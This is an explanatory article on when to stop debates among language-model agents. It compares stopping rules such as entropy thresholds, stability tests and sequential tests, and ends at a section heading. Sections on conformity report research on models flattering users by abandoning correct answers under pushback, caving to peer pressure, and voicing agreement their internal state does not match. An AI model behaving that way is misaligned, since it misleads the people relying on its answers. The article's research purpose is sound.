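# When to stop a debate between language models, and how to detect conformity behind their agreement

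## Debate between language models and the decision to stop it

In multi-agent debate, several language model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Each agent is a running instance of a language model with its own prompt and its own earlier replies, and all the agents may be copies of a single model. Debate is meant to help the agents catch each other's mistakes. It usually ends after a number of rounds fixed in advance.

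### The standard protocol

The version that most later work copies comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, who posted a first version in May 2023. It runs like this:

1. Each agent gets the question and answers it alone, giving its reasoning. This is Round 0.
2. The system pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response.
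3. All agents revise at once, so each of them reacts to what its peers wrote in the round before.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system returns the majority answer.

(The figures of Du and colleagues label the independent answers Round 1. Several later papers count from zero, so that Round 1 is the first answer an agent writes after seeing its peers, and that is the sense of the term from here on.)

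Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put the same procedure into symbols. Write $l_i$ for the model behind agent $i$, $q$ for the question and $g_i^t$ for the agent's response in round $t$. Then

$$g_i^0 \sim l_i(P_{\text{starting}}(q)), \qquad g_i^t \sim l_i(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\, o_i^t,\, g_i^{t-1})),$$

where $P$ stands for the prompt and $o_i^t$ collects the other agents' responses from round $t-1$. After the last round $T$ the answer is the majority over all the $g_i^T$. Two details matter later. An agent's own previous response is part of its input, next to those of its peers. And the sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its response, so an agent may change its answer on a second try even if the peers had no influence on it.

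Du and colleagues give an example in which two agents count the gems in a chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so there are 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. In Round 0 one agent answers 225 and the other 595. After one exchange the first agent corrects its ruby count but makes a new mistake with the emeralds and answers 560. After the second exchange it answers 595.

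On arithmetic problems, three GPT-3.5 agents reached 81.8% accuracy with debate, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 75.0% for a plain majority vote over independent answers. Voting alone therefore accounts for more than half of the gain. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but plain voting is still the right baseline for judging debate.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that the agents converge, but in practice they nearly always did. Du and colleagues describe them as "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train assistants. Rewording the prompt could lengthen or shorten a debate. Agents whose prompt presented the others' opinions as "additional advice" converged more slowly than agents told to answer "based off" those opinions, and the slower debates produced better answers on grade-school maths problems.

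An older proposal, also called debate, works differently. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have two agents argue in a zero-sum game before a human judge, who picks a winner. The purpose is to train honest systems on questions that the judge could not settle alone. The debate ends when it reaches a set number of statements, or when one side resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues explicitly reject stopping when the judge feels ready to decide, since the next statement may bring up something the judge had overlooked.

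The protocol of Du and colleagues has no judge and assigns no sides. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, call it consensus-seeking rather than competitive, and argue that the push towards consensus filters out disagreements that carried information. Without a judge, the protocol relies on agreement among the agents instead of a judge's decision, so it needs a rule for when to trust that agreement.

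### What a stopping rule has to settle

A stopping rule determines after each round whether the debate continues. Once it ends, someone still has to decide whether to return an answer and, if so, which one. The standard protocol runs a fixed number of rounds and always returns the majority answer from the last round.

The defaults can fail. In one multiple-choice example from Du and colleagues, three agents start with A, C and D, and after the exchange all three answer D, which is correct. A system that had to answer at Round 0 would have had no majority to use. When a Round 0 majority does exist, the system can still return it instead of the final majority, and it may be the better answer. If the agents stay split on an important question, handing it to a person can be better than any vote.

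The number of model calls is the easy part of a debate's compute to calculate. If $N$ agents each answer once and then revise $R$ times, they make $N(R+1)$ calls. With three agents, Round 0 takes 3 calls and one exchange brings the total to 6. Five rounds, counting Round 0, take 15 calls, so stopping after Round 1 saves 9 of them. In some papers, the five rounds don't include Round 0, which brings the total to 18.

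Counting calls underestimates the computation a debate uses, though, because every revision prompt includes the other agents' responses. In one exchange among $N$ agents, each agent reads $N-1$ responses, for a total of $N(N-1)$, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. In the experiments in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of ten small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when debating as when each agent revised alone.

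Skipping the debate when all the models already agree saves fewer tokens than one might expect. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions and debate only those on which they disagreed, about a fifth of the total. Average use across all the questions still doubled, from 3,500 tokens a question to 7,019, which is roughly 16,600 extra tokens for each question debated.

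Stopping too early prevents a correction that the next round would have brought. Had the debate about the gems ended after its first exchange, the system would have had two answers, 560 and 595, and no majority. Stopping too late wastes calls and gives agents that were right more chances to change to a wrong answer. Wynn and colleagues found groups whose accuracy fell as the debate went on.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how often verdicts changed in each round of debate when a panel of seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct. In the first exchange, 11.8% of the individual verdicts changed, compared with 0.7% in the second and 0.1% in the third. The third exchange took seven more calls per program and changed two verdicts out of 2,037. A fixed schedule of many rounds looks hard to defend on these figures, although they come from one panel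 on one kind of task, and the gem example shows that a second exchange is sometimes the decisive one.

### Flips, collapse and conformity

A verdict is an agent's answer in a round, excluding its reasoning, and a flip is a change in that agent's verdict from one round to the next. The weaker agent in the gem example flipped twice, from 225 to 560 and from 560 to 595.

A flip is a change in one agent's answer, while collapse and correction are changes in the group's majority. In a collapse, a correct majority in Round 0 becomes a wrong majority by the end of the debate, and a correction is the reverse. If five agents split 3 to 2 on a yes-or-no question, one flip can cause either, but if they start out unanimous, it takes at least three. A debate that starts without a majority, like the one that began with A, C and D, counts as neither, however it ends.

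Other authors use the word "collapse" in other senses, which makes figures hard to compare across papers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines "disagreement collapse" as a debate that starts split, with at least one agent right, and does not end in unanimous agreement on the correct answer. For example, one of three agents may start with the correct answer while the other two share a wrong one. If only one of those two switches to the correct answer, the debate still counts as a disagreement collapse, even though the majority vote has become correct. Shu uses "collapse" to mean that disagreement disappears, whatever happens to accuracy.

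An agent shows sycophantic conformity when it adopts its peers' answer because they hold it, without a reason that bears on the question. The idea grew out of research on a single assistant talking to a user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues waited for an assistant to answer correctly, then said they did not think the answer was right and asked whether it was sure. Assistants often apologised, and some changed their answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

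Language models can still drop a stated answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) from five families of open models. The behavior appeared in every checkpoint that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and was largely absent from the raw models.

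Peers exert a different kind of pressure than a single user does, because there are several of them, they usually give arguments, and the debate prompt instructs each agent to use what they wrote. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared the two kinds of pressure on one small model, using questions it reliably got right on its own. The model abandoned the correct answer in 44% of cases when a user flatly asserted a wrong one, and in about 76% when a panel of three peers all argued for the same wrong answer. Much of the panel's effect came from a closing line stating that all of them agreed. This is a harsher test than an ordinary debate, because the panel was staged and its members never wavered. Wynn and colleagues found something similar in live debates, where an agent with a correct answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent shared it.

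An agent is sometimes right to follow its peers. If four other agents are each right more often than not and have independently reached the same answer, one that differs from its own, their agreement is evidence, and the agent would do worse to ignore it. This evidence is weaker when the agents are copies of one model and share its blind spots, but it is rarely worthless, which makes conformity hard to judge from the outcome.

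### Whether the answer is right, and why the agents agree

It is easy to confuse whether the agreed answer is correct with whether the agents came to agree for a reason, but either can be true without the other.

| | Agents changed for a reason that bears on the question | Agents changed because their peers held the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed answer is correct** | One agent points out a slip; the others check it and revise | The majority happens to be right and the rest fall in line |
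| **Agreed answer is wrong** | A plausible but flawed argument persuades the group | The majority is wrong and the rest fall in line |

Agents often conform to a correct answer, though people tend to forget this case. Hao and colleagues looked for agents that kept their answer when asked to reconsider alone, but switched to a peer's answer when shown the peers' verdicts without any reasoning. They counted 960 switches that fit this pattern of apparent conformity. More than a third (349) went from wrong to correct, 295 went from correct to wrong, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another.

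Seeing the peers' reasoning did not reliably lead the agent to the correct answer either. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' verdicts but changed it when it also saw their reasoning. Of these changes, 146 (30%) went from wrong to correct and 166 went from correct to wrong. These figures do not establish that reasoning does more harm than bare verdicts, because they cover only cases in which the agent kept its answer after seeing the verdicts alone. Hao and colleagues describe all of these results only as patterns of response. An agent that sees nothing but "C" may go back to the question and work out for itself why C is right.

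An agent may also report agreement that its internal state does not match. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for an agent's original premise in its activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) after the agent had given in to the majority. In a control that hid or removed the agent's own earlier answer, agents that gave in still represented the premise in all four models tested. When the earlier answer stayed in view, however, the Llama model among the four retained almost nothing of the premise. Where some agents agree only outwardly, a count of converted agents includes them along with the agents the debate persuaded.

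If an answer is right, the cause of the agreement doesn't matter for that answer, but conformity removes the extra support that unanimity seems to give. If two of five agents merely followed the other three, the group has no more evidence than it had at Round 0, even though five matching votes look like stronger evidence than three. An answer key is enough to tell the rows of the table apart. The columns are harder to tell apart because the final votes look the same in both. Verdict entropy, a measure of how widely the votes are spread, is zero in all four cells whenever the agreement is unanimous.

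### A running example

Code is convenient for studying such cases because running it shows who was right. On the 291 programs for which every judge in Shu's panel gave a usable verdict in every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

The following case is invented, and much smaller. Five agents judge whether this Python function is correct:

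```python
def last_n(items, n):
    """Return the last n items of a list, for any n from 0 to len(items)."""
    return items[-n:]
```

The function works for every `n` from 1 upwards but fails when `n = 0`. Python treats `-0` as `0`, so `items[-0:]` is the whole list instead of an empty one. For example, `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` returns `[4, 7, 9]`. The correct verdict is therefore "fail".

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Vote |
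|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 0** | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 to 2 for "pass" |
| **Round 1** | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 to 0 for "pass" |

Agents D and E flip. The majority is wrong in both rounds, so this is neither a collapse nor a correction.

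## Stopping when the answers agree or stop changing

The simplest rule stops the debate after a fixed number of rounds. Other rules depend on the votes in the current round, on how the votes have changed, or on the text the agents write. These rules also need a cap on the number of rounds, since the agents may never agree, and the designer has to choose a fallback for the system to return at the cap. The fallbacks in this table come from the studies discussed below.

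| Rule | Input | Stops when | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | Round number | The set round ends | Majority of the last round |
| First majority | Current votes | More than half the agents agree | Answer with the highest stated confidence |
| Unanimity | Current votes | All agents agree | First-majority rule |
| Entropy threshold | Current votes | Verdict entropy falls below a threshold | First-majority rule |
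| Stable distribution | Number of correct agents on each of many labelled questions | The distribution barely moves for two rounds | Majority of the last round |
| Stable meaning | Successive drafts of one text | The drafts barely differ for two rounds | Last draft |
| Deadlock or swapping | Both agents' answers in successive rounds | The pair repeats or trades its answers twice running | Vote among new agents |

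### Fixed rounds, first majority and unanimity

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a sequential test in place of a fixed number of rounds. According to the paper, Du and colleagues used two rounds and later work used three to five, but no single number suits both easy and hard questions, because agents settle easy ones in the first round and may still disagree about hard ones after the fifth.

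A pilot can make the choice of a fixed number of rounds less arbitrary. In the pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy and the share of unanimous votes had both largely levelled off by Round 4, so the main experiments used four rounds. Fifty questions are enough to find such a plateau, but too few to choose between stopping at Round 3 and stopping at Round 4.

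The first-majority rule ends the debate once more than half the agents give the same answer. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of agents, that happens in the first round if every agent gives a valid answer. If the agents also give their first answers independently, the debate is a majority vote. That may well be the right choice, but the result doesn't come from discussion.

Unanimity is stricter and gets harder to reach as the group grows. If each agent independently gave the leading answer 90% of the time, three agents would all give it in 73% of cases and seven in 48%. One agent that keeps giving a different answer can keep the debate going until the cap.

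### Verdict entropy and its threshold

An entropy threshold allows some disagreement to remain. Let $p_i$ be the share of agents that give answer $i$ in a round. Verdict entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits, and options without votes add nothing. For a 2–1 split, $H = \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 \approx 0.92$. The maximum for $m$ options is $H_{\max} = \log_2 m$, which is 1 bit for two options, 2 for four and 3.32 for ten.

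Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop the debate when $H$ falls below

$$\theta = H_{\max}\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $k$ a scaling factor. The term in brackets grows with $n$, so a larger group can stop with more disagreement left. They tried several values of $k$ on a separate set of 100 four-option questions and kept the one with the best average accuracy, 0.14. That gives these thresholds:

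| Agents | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 2.08 |

With three agents and four options, a 2–1 split (0.92) is above the threshold of 0.69, so only unanimity ends the debate. With five agents, a 3–2 split (0.97) falls just below 1.01 and ends it. Seven agents produce a stranger pattern:

| Split of seven votes, four options | Entropy | Decision at θ ≈ 1.25 |
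|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 0.59 | Stop |
| 4–3 | 0.99 | Stop |
| 5–1–1 | 1.15 | Stop |
| 4–2–1 | 1.38 | Continue |
| 3–3–1 | 1.45 | Continue |
| 3–2–2 | 1.56 | Continue |
| 4–1–1–1 | 1.66 | Continue |

A 4–3 vote ends the debate but a 4–2–1 vote does not, even though the leading answer has four votes in both and a larger lead in the second. A single changed vote can overturn a 4–3 majority, whereas after 4–2–1 it can produce a tie at worst. At the bottom of the table, a 4–1–1–1 vote has higher entropy than a 3–3–1 tie, even though its leading answer has a majority and a three-vote lead.

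This happens because entropy measures how widely the votes spread over the options, and three dissenters who choose different answers spread them more than three who agree. This is partly reasonable, since a 4–3 vote leaves only two candidates, while scattered votes may be a sign of guessing. But if the system is going to return the leading answer, the margin is more relevant because it directly measures how secure the lead is.

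The number of options causes a second problem. The entropy of three agents' answers can't exceed $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, however many options there are, but $H_{\max}$ keeps growing with the number of options. On a ten-option question the threshold for three agents is 1.14, so a 2–1 vote stops the debate, though it didn't with four options. With five agents, the debate stops even at 2–2–1 (entropy 1.52, threshold 1.67), which leaves no single "most-supported answer" to return.

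On yes-or-no questions, the formula is too strict. It requires groups of three or five to be unanimous and allows one dissenter in a group of seven. The same value of $k$ therefore requires near-unanimity with two options but less than a majority with ten.

For example, the five agents judging `last_n` choose between two options, and their Round 0 vote of 3 to 2 for "pass" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. This is above the threshold of 0.50, so the debate continues. In Round 1 all five vote "pass", the entropy drops to 0, and the system stops and returns the wrong answer. A unanimity rule would also stop in Round 1, and a first-majority rule would have returned "pass" in Round 0. If agents D and E had not changed their votes before the cap, the fallback would also have returned "pass".

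### How the entropy rule performed

Bilgin and colleagues tested the rules on 100 questions from each of four datasets. CUAD and StrategyQA both contain yes-or-no questions, the first about contracts and the second requiring several steps of reasoning. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain exam questions with four and ten options, respectively. Groups of three, five or seven agents debated for up to five rounds, and the team repeated every setting five times. The agents ran on one of three small open models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B), a mixture of those three, or GPT-5-mini.

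They applied all the vote-based rules to the same debates, which removes one source of noise from the comparison. But the agents spoke in turn, so later speakers in the first round had already read the earlier answers. Because there was no Round 0 of independent answers, even first-round agreement may be partly due to peer influence.

The entropy rule did best with seven agents on MMLU-Pro. The figures in brackets are tokens generated per question:

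| Model | Single agent | First majority | Unanimity | Entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 39.0% (395) | 43.2% (4,801) | 43.0% (6,727) | 45.0% (3,150) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% (458) | 46.4% (2,602) | 46.6% (4,119) | 47.0% (1,860) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% (443) | 52.6% (2,176) | 51.4% (2,977) | 53.8% (1,725) |
| Mixture of the three | n/a | 50.6% (2,919) | 50.8% (6,256) | 51.0% (1,924) |
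| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% (979) | 82.6% (4,656) | 82.8% (4,989) | 82.6% (4,656) |

For the small models and their mixture, the entropy rule generated 21% to 34% fewer tokens than first majority. Most of this reduction comes from the thresholds. With ten options and seven agents, the debate can stop when the votes are split 3–2–2, long before any answer has a majority. On StrategyQA, where the formula requires near-unanimity, the entropy rule generated no fewer tokens than first majority. With three Qwen agents, it scored 68.6% with 388 tokens, while first majority scored 68.8% with 347.

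The accuracy gains over first majority are only 0.4 to 1.8 points for the small models and their mixture, and the standard deviation across the five runs is often larger than the gain. The significance tests compare each rule only with a single agent, so they don't show whether one rule is more accurate than another. The evidence for the token savings is stronger, although the counts leave out the tokens the agents read.

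In other cases, a single agent did better. GPT-5-mini alone answered 83.4% of the contract questions correctly using 670 tokens per question, while seven copies under the entropy rule answered 80.2% correctly using 4,034. Llama and Qwen also did better alone on the contracts, as did Qwen on StrategyQA. Debate did help Phi-4-mini on StrategyQA, where three agents under the entropy rule scored 67.6% and one agent scored 59.2%. The study didn't include a plain vote over independent answers, so its results can't separate the effect of debating from the effect of asking more than once.

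Bilgin and colleagues also tried using GPT-5-mini as a judge. It scored each argument on eight criteria, such as logical structure and evidence quality, and the debate ended when the same answer led in the first two rounds. With three Phi-4-mini agents, this raised accuracy on MMLU from 62.0% under the entropy rule to 67.2%. But GPT-5-mini answers 90.8% of those questions correctly by itself, so asking it directly would have been simpler on this task.

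### Waiting for the votes to settle

Entropy describes one round at a time, so it is the same whether every agent in a 4–3 split keeps its answer or several switch sides and the split is still 4–3. Counting how often agents change their answers between rounds distinguishes the two cases.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, combine both signals into one score,

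$$U_t = \frac{H_t}{2\log n} + \frac{\text{flips in round } t}{2n}.$$

The debate stops when the leading answer stays the same and $U_t$ stays below one third for two consecutive transitions between rounds. The required number of transitions is called the rule's patience. In the `last_n` example, the answers in Round 1 have zero entropy and two of the five agents flipped, so $U = 0 + 2/10 = 0.2$. That is one stable transition, so the rule requires another round before accepting the unanimous "pass". If no agent flips back, the debate returns the same wrong answer one round later.

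The experiment used eight copies of GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks. Each agent read two randomly chosen peers per round, for up to 14 rounds, including the one in which agents answered independently.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 rounds | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Stop after two exchanges | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| Leading answer stable | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| Leading answer stable and low $U$ | 77.2% | 18,600 |

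The short fixed schedule used the least compute and did at least as well as the alternatives. Part of that result follows from the design, because both adaptive rules required two stable transitions, which take at least two exchanges, so neither could stop before the fixed schedule. A patience of one, requiring only one stable transition, would have made the compute comparison fairer but risked stopping on a coincidence.

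The finding mostly holds for newer models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, stopping after two exchanges beat the full 14 rounds on all three of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond (58.7% against 54.7%). Across four models and the same three benchmarks, the short debate did worse in three of the twelve combinations, most clearly with GPT-4.1 on grade-school maths (91.3% against 96.0%). A proposed adaptive rule should still have to outperform two exchanges followed by a vote.

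### A stable distribution of correct answers

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, look for stability across a whole set of questions. Seven agents act as judges, deciding for example which of two responses is better. After each round the method counts how many of the seven are correct on each question, which gives one number from 0 to 7 per question. It then does the following:

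1. It fits a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to these counts. A binomial distribution describes the number of successes in seven tries with a fixed chance of success. In a Beta-Binomial, that chance itself varies, following a Beta distribution. With $S_t$ for the count in round $t$,

$$S_t \sim w_t\,\mathrm{BB}(7, \alpha_1^t, \beta_1^t) + (1-w_t)\,\mathrm{BB}(7, \alpha_2^t, \beta_2^t).$$

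2. From the fitted parameters it derives $F^t$, the cumulative distribution of the judges' rate of correct answers in that round.
3. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the curves of two successive rounds, $D_t = \sup_\psi |F^t(\psi) - F^{t-1}(\psi)|$.
4. It stops once $D_t < 0.05$ for two rounds in a row, or after ten rounds.

The mixture has two components because the counts of correct judges cluster at both extremes. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs, all seven judges were right or all seven were wrong on most questions by Round 2. The patience of two rounds was also useful, because in one series with Gemini 2.0 Flash the statistic dropped below 0.05 by Round 3, rose again, and didn't settle until Round 6.

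Over 22 combinations of model and dataset, the rule stopped after 2 to 8 rounds, 5.1 on average, and lost at most about one percentage point against the full ten. However, ten rounds is an easy baseline to beat. Hu and colleagues also compared the rule with a fixed three rounds for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rule gained between 0.03 and 0.61 points, with standard errors of two points or more, and used four to eight rounds. They describe it as using fewer rounds on average, which contradicts their own figures.

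Stopping when the answers stabilize also doesn't prevent a debate from making them worse. With Llama-3.1-8B on questions about sport, a plain majority vote scored 81.8% and ten rounds of debate scored 74.0%. The stability rule stopped the debate at Round 7, with a score of 73.7%. Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats the initial vote, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the agents' responses are independent for a given underlying interpretation of the task, which is false when agents copy one another.

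The distribution can even stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose all seven judges are right on 60 of 100 questions and all wrong on the other 40. If they all switch from wrong to right on five questions in the next round and from right to wrong on five others, the counts don't change and $D_t$ is zero.

The method's main limitation is that it needs an answer key to count correct judges. It produces a single stopping round for a whole labelled set, so in practice it chooses the length of a fixed schedule. It can't determine whether a debate about a new question should end.

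*SMADE-IE* (2026), a system in which agents debate how to label information in a text, tests for stability within a single debate and without an answer key. It keeps a probability distribution for each candidate label and can stop on either of two signals. The first is a high probability that the leading label is ahead of its closest rival, a margin that entropy does not test. The second is that the distributions have almost stopped changing, which lets the debate end when candidates are so similar in meaning that none takes a clear lead.

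### Stable meaning

Some tasks have no fixed answer options to count votes for. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) studied a loop in which a Writer agent drafts an answer from retrieved passages and a Critic agent comments on it. The stopping problem is similar to a debate's, though the loop is not a debate because there is only one answer and no vote.

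The method turns each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the latest draft has moved from the previous one:

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}).$$

The loop stops when the distance $d_t$ stays below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds, or after six rounds. For a question asking whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances after the first draft were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162, while its quality score had risen from 0.54 to 0.62.

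On 60 test questions that require combining several passages, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, and average quality fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality scores came from an 8-billion-parameter model and were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. Stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens at about the same quality. Returning the first draft saved 86% and had the highest average quality of all the practical policies, 0.030 above six full rounds. Shrivastava notes that the answers are short and that longer writing might benefit more from revision.

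Two alternatives did worse. Waiting for the Critic to approve the draft saved nothing, because the loop still ran all six rounds on average. Scoring each draft with the judge and stopping when the score stopped rising cut the rounds to 2.4 but more than doubled the tokens. A policy that picked the best-scoring draft in hindsight scored 0.115 higher than the full loop, so there were better drafts that none of the stopping signals identified.

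In a debate, distance in meaning could mislead about whether an agent has changed its verdict. An agent could keep its whole explanation of `items[-n:]` and change only the last word from "fail" to "pass", which might barely move the embedding. Another could move the embedding further by rewording everything, yet keep its verdict. Where the task has discrete answers, comparing the verdicts is safer and takes less compute.

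### Deadlock and answer-swapping

The votes can also show that a debate is making no progress. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with two agents built on different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. If their independent answers match, the system returns that answer at once. Otherwise the two debate, and the system checks for two patterns.

In a deadlock, both agents keep their answers and still disagree. In a swap, each adopts the other's answer, so that A and B become B and A. With $y_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s answer in round $t$, a swap has occurred when

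$$y_{1,t} = y_{2,t-1} \quad \text{and} \quad y_{2,t} = y_{1,t-1}.$$

A counter for each pattern goes up by one whenever the pattern occurs and resets to zero when the pattern breaks. The debate ends when either counter reaches two. Entropy could not replace these counters, because the entropy of two different answers is always 1 bit, whether the agents keep their answers or swap them.

One of the examples in *HCP-MAD* asks for the age of a phone. Suzy's phone is one year old, Ben's is twice as old as hers, and Brandon's is four times as old as Ben's, which makes eight years. One agent answers 12 and the other 8. Each then announces that it agrees with the other, and they are as far apart as before. (The example as printed has the agents keep these new answers in the next round, which by the formula is not a second swap. It is probably a slip.)

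If a counter reaches two, or the pair reaches the cap of four rounds including Round 0, the system calls in five new agents. The cap is for pairs that fit neither pattern, such as one whose answers went from B and D to D and B, then A and D, then C and B. Two of the new agents solve the question from scratch, and three read a summary of the debate. Each agent has one vote, and the two independent agents each get an extra third of a vote if they agree. In the example about age, four of the five agents gave the correct answer, 8.

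On 1,474 MMLU questions, the stages performed as follows:

| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the pair | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote among five new agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Accuracy is lower in the later rows mostly because the questions are harder, so it is weak evidence about the methods. The ablations, in which Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time, are more useful. Removing the deadlock and swap counters raised token use on MMLU from 1,977 to 2,753 per question and hardly changed accuracy (86.0% without them, 86.3% with them). On GPQA-Diamond, the counters reduced token use by 11% and accuracy was 2.5 points higher with them, but that is a difference of five of the 198 questions.

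Stopping when the models agreed at the start saved more tokens. Without this rule, token use on MMLU doubled to 3,951 and accuracy was 86.4%, about one question better. This is good evidence for skipping the debate when two different models agree from the start. Using different models matters, because accuracy fell to 82.8% when both agents ran on the same one. Agreement that appears only after an exchange deserves less trust. Among the seven judges in Shu's study, reconsidering the question and seeing the others' verdicts explained most of the convergence, and the arguments explained little.

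*HCP-MAD* changes who answers once a debate has failed. A good stopping decision may help little without a good way of choosing the answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide after each round whether to continue, and to pick the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B agents, the full system scored 83.8% on grade-school maths and 67.2% on MMLU. When the trained model only decided when to stop, and a majority vote picked the answer, the scores were 79.4% and 62.4%. A fixed three rounds with the trained model picking the answer scored slightly higher, at 81.8% and 63.6%.

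## Calibrating a stopping rule against correct outcomes

None of the thresholds above, such as stopping when verdict entropy falls below 0.50, comes with an estimate of how often the returned answer is wrong. Measuring that rate requires labelled debates, meaning past debates on questions with a known correct answer. The simplest method is to replay the stopping rule on a few hundred of them, calculate the share of returned answers that were wrong, and tighten the threshold until that share is acceptable. More elaborate methods try to derive a guarantee from the same data.

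### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It decides between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in, and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* applies it as follows:

1. After each round, a language model acting as judge reads the agents' latest positions and returns a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1 for how closely they agree.
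2. Two distributions, fitted beforehand to past debates, describe the scores to expect. $f_1$ is for debates that are ready to stop and $f_0$ for debates that are not.
3. The system adds up the logarithm of the ratio between the two, $\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \ln \frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$.
4. If $\Lambda_R$ reaches the upper boundary $A = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, the system accepts the agreement and stops. If it falls to the lower boundary $B = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, the system stops and reports that there is no consensus. In between, the debate continues, up to a cap of eight rounds.

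Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of accepting a debate that belongs to $f_0$, and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of rejecting one that belongs to $f_1$. With both at 0.05, the boundaries are $\pm\ln 19 \approx \pm 2.94$, so the debate ends once the scores are at least 19 times as likely under one distribution as under the other.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how common bad debates are as well as on the error rate $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ alone does not give that share. If both error rates are exactly 5%, about 0.6% of accepted debates are bad when 10% of all debates belong to $f_0$, and 5% are bad when half do.

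Both distributions are Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. For the paper's worked example, $f_0$ is Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37, and $f_1$ is Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67. The evidence from a score $s$ then works out as

$$\ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} \approx -0.577 + 2.5\ln s - 3\ln(1-s).$$

| Score | Evidence added | Decision if it is the first score |
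|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.93 | Stop, no consensus |
| 0.52 | about 0 | Continue |
| 0.60 | 0.89 | Continue |
| 0.70 | 2.14 | Continue |
| 0.78 | 3.34 | Stop, accept |
| 0.85 | 4.71 | Stop, accept |

(The paper prints 3.50 for a score of 0.78 and puts the neutral point at 0.55 rather than 0.52. Both look like slips, and neither changes a decision in the example.)

A score of 0.85 ends the debate at once. After a score of 0.60, the debate continues, and if the next round scores 0.70, the total rises to 3.04 and the debate stops.

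Adding up the evidence like this assumes that each score is an independent observation, which isn't true in a debate because the agents carry their positions from one round to the next. If the agents are stuck and the judge returns 0.60 four times in a row, the total climbs to 3.58 and the system accepts the agreement, even though the agents' positions haven't changed since the first round.

The paper simulates milder versions of this problem. With uncorrelated scores, the two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, well under the nominal 5%. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% when the correlation between successive rounds was 0.41, and to 6.5% and 7.2% when it was 0.6. The paper assumes that correlations in real debates plausibly range from 0.2 to 0.5, but doesn't measure them. They could be much higher. In Shu's panel, fewer than 1% of verdicts changed in the second exchange, and a judge that reads nearly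 identical positions will probably return nearly identical scores.

### Agreement or correctness as the target

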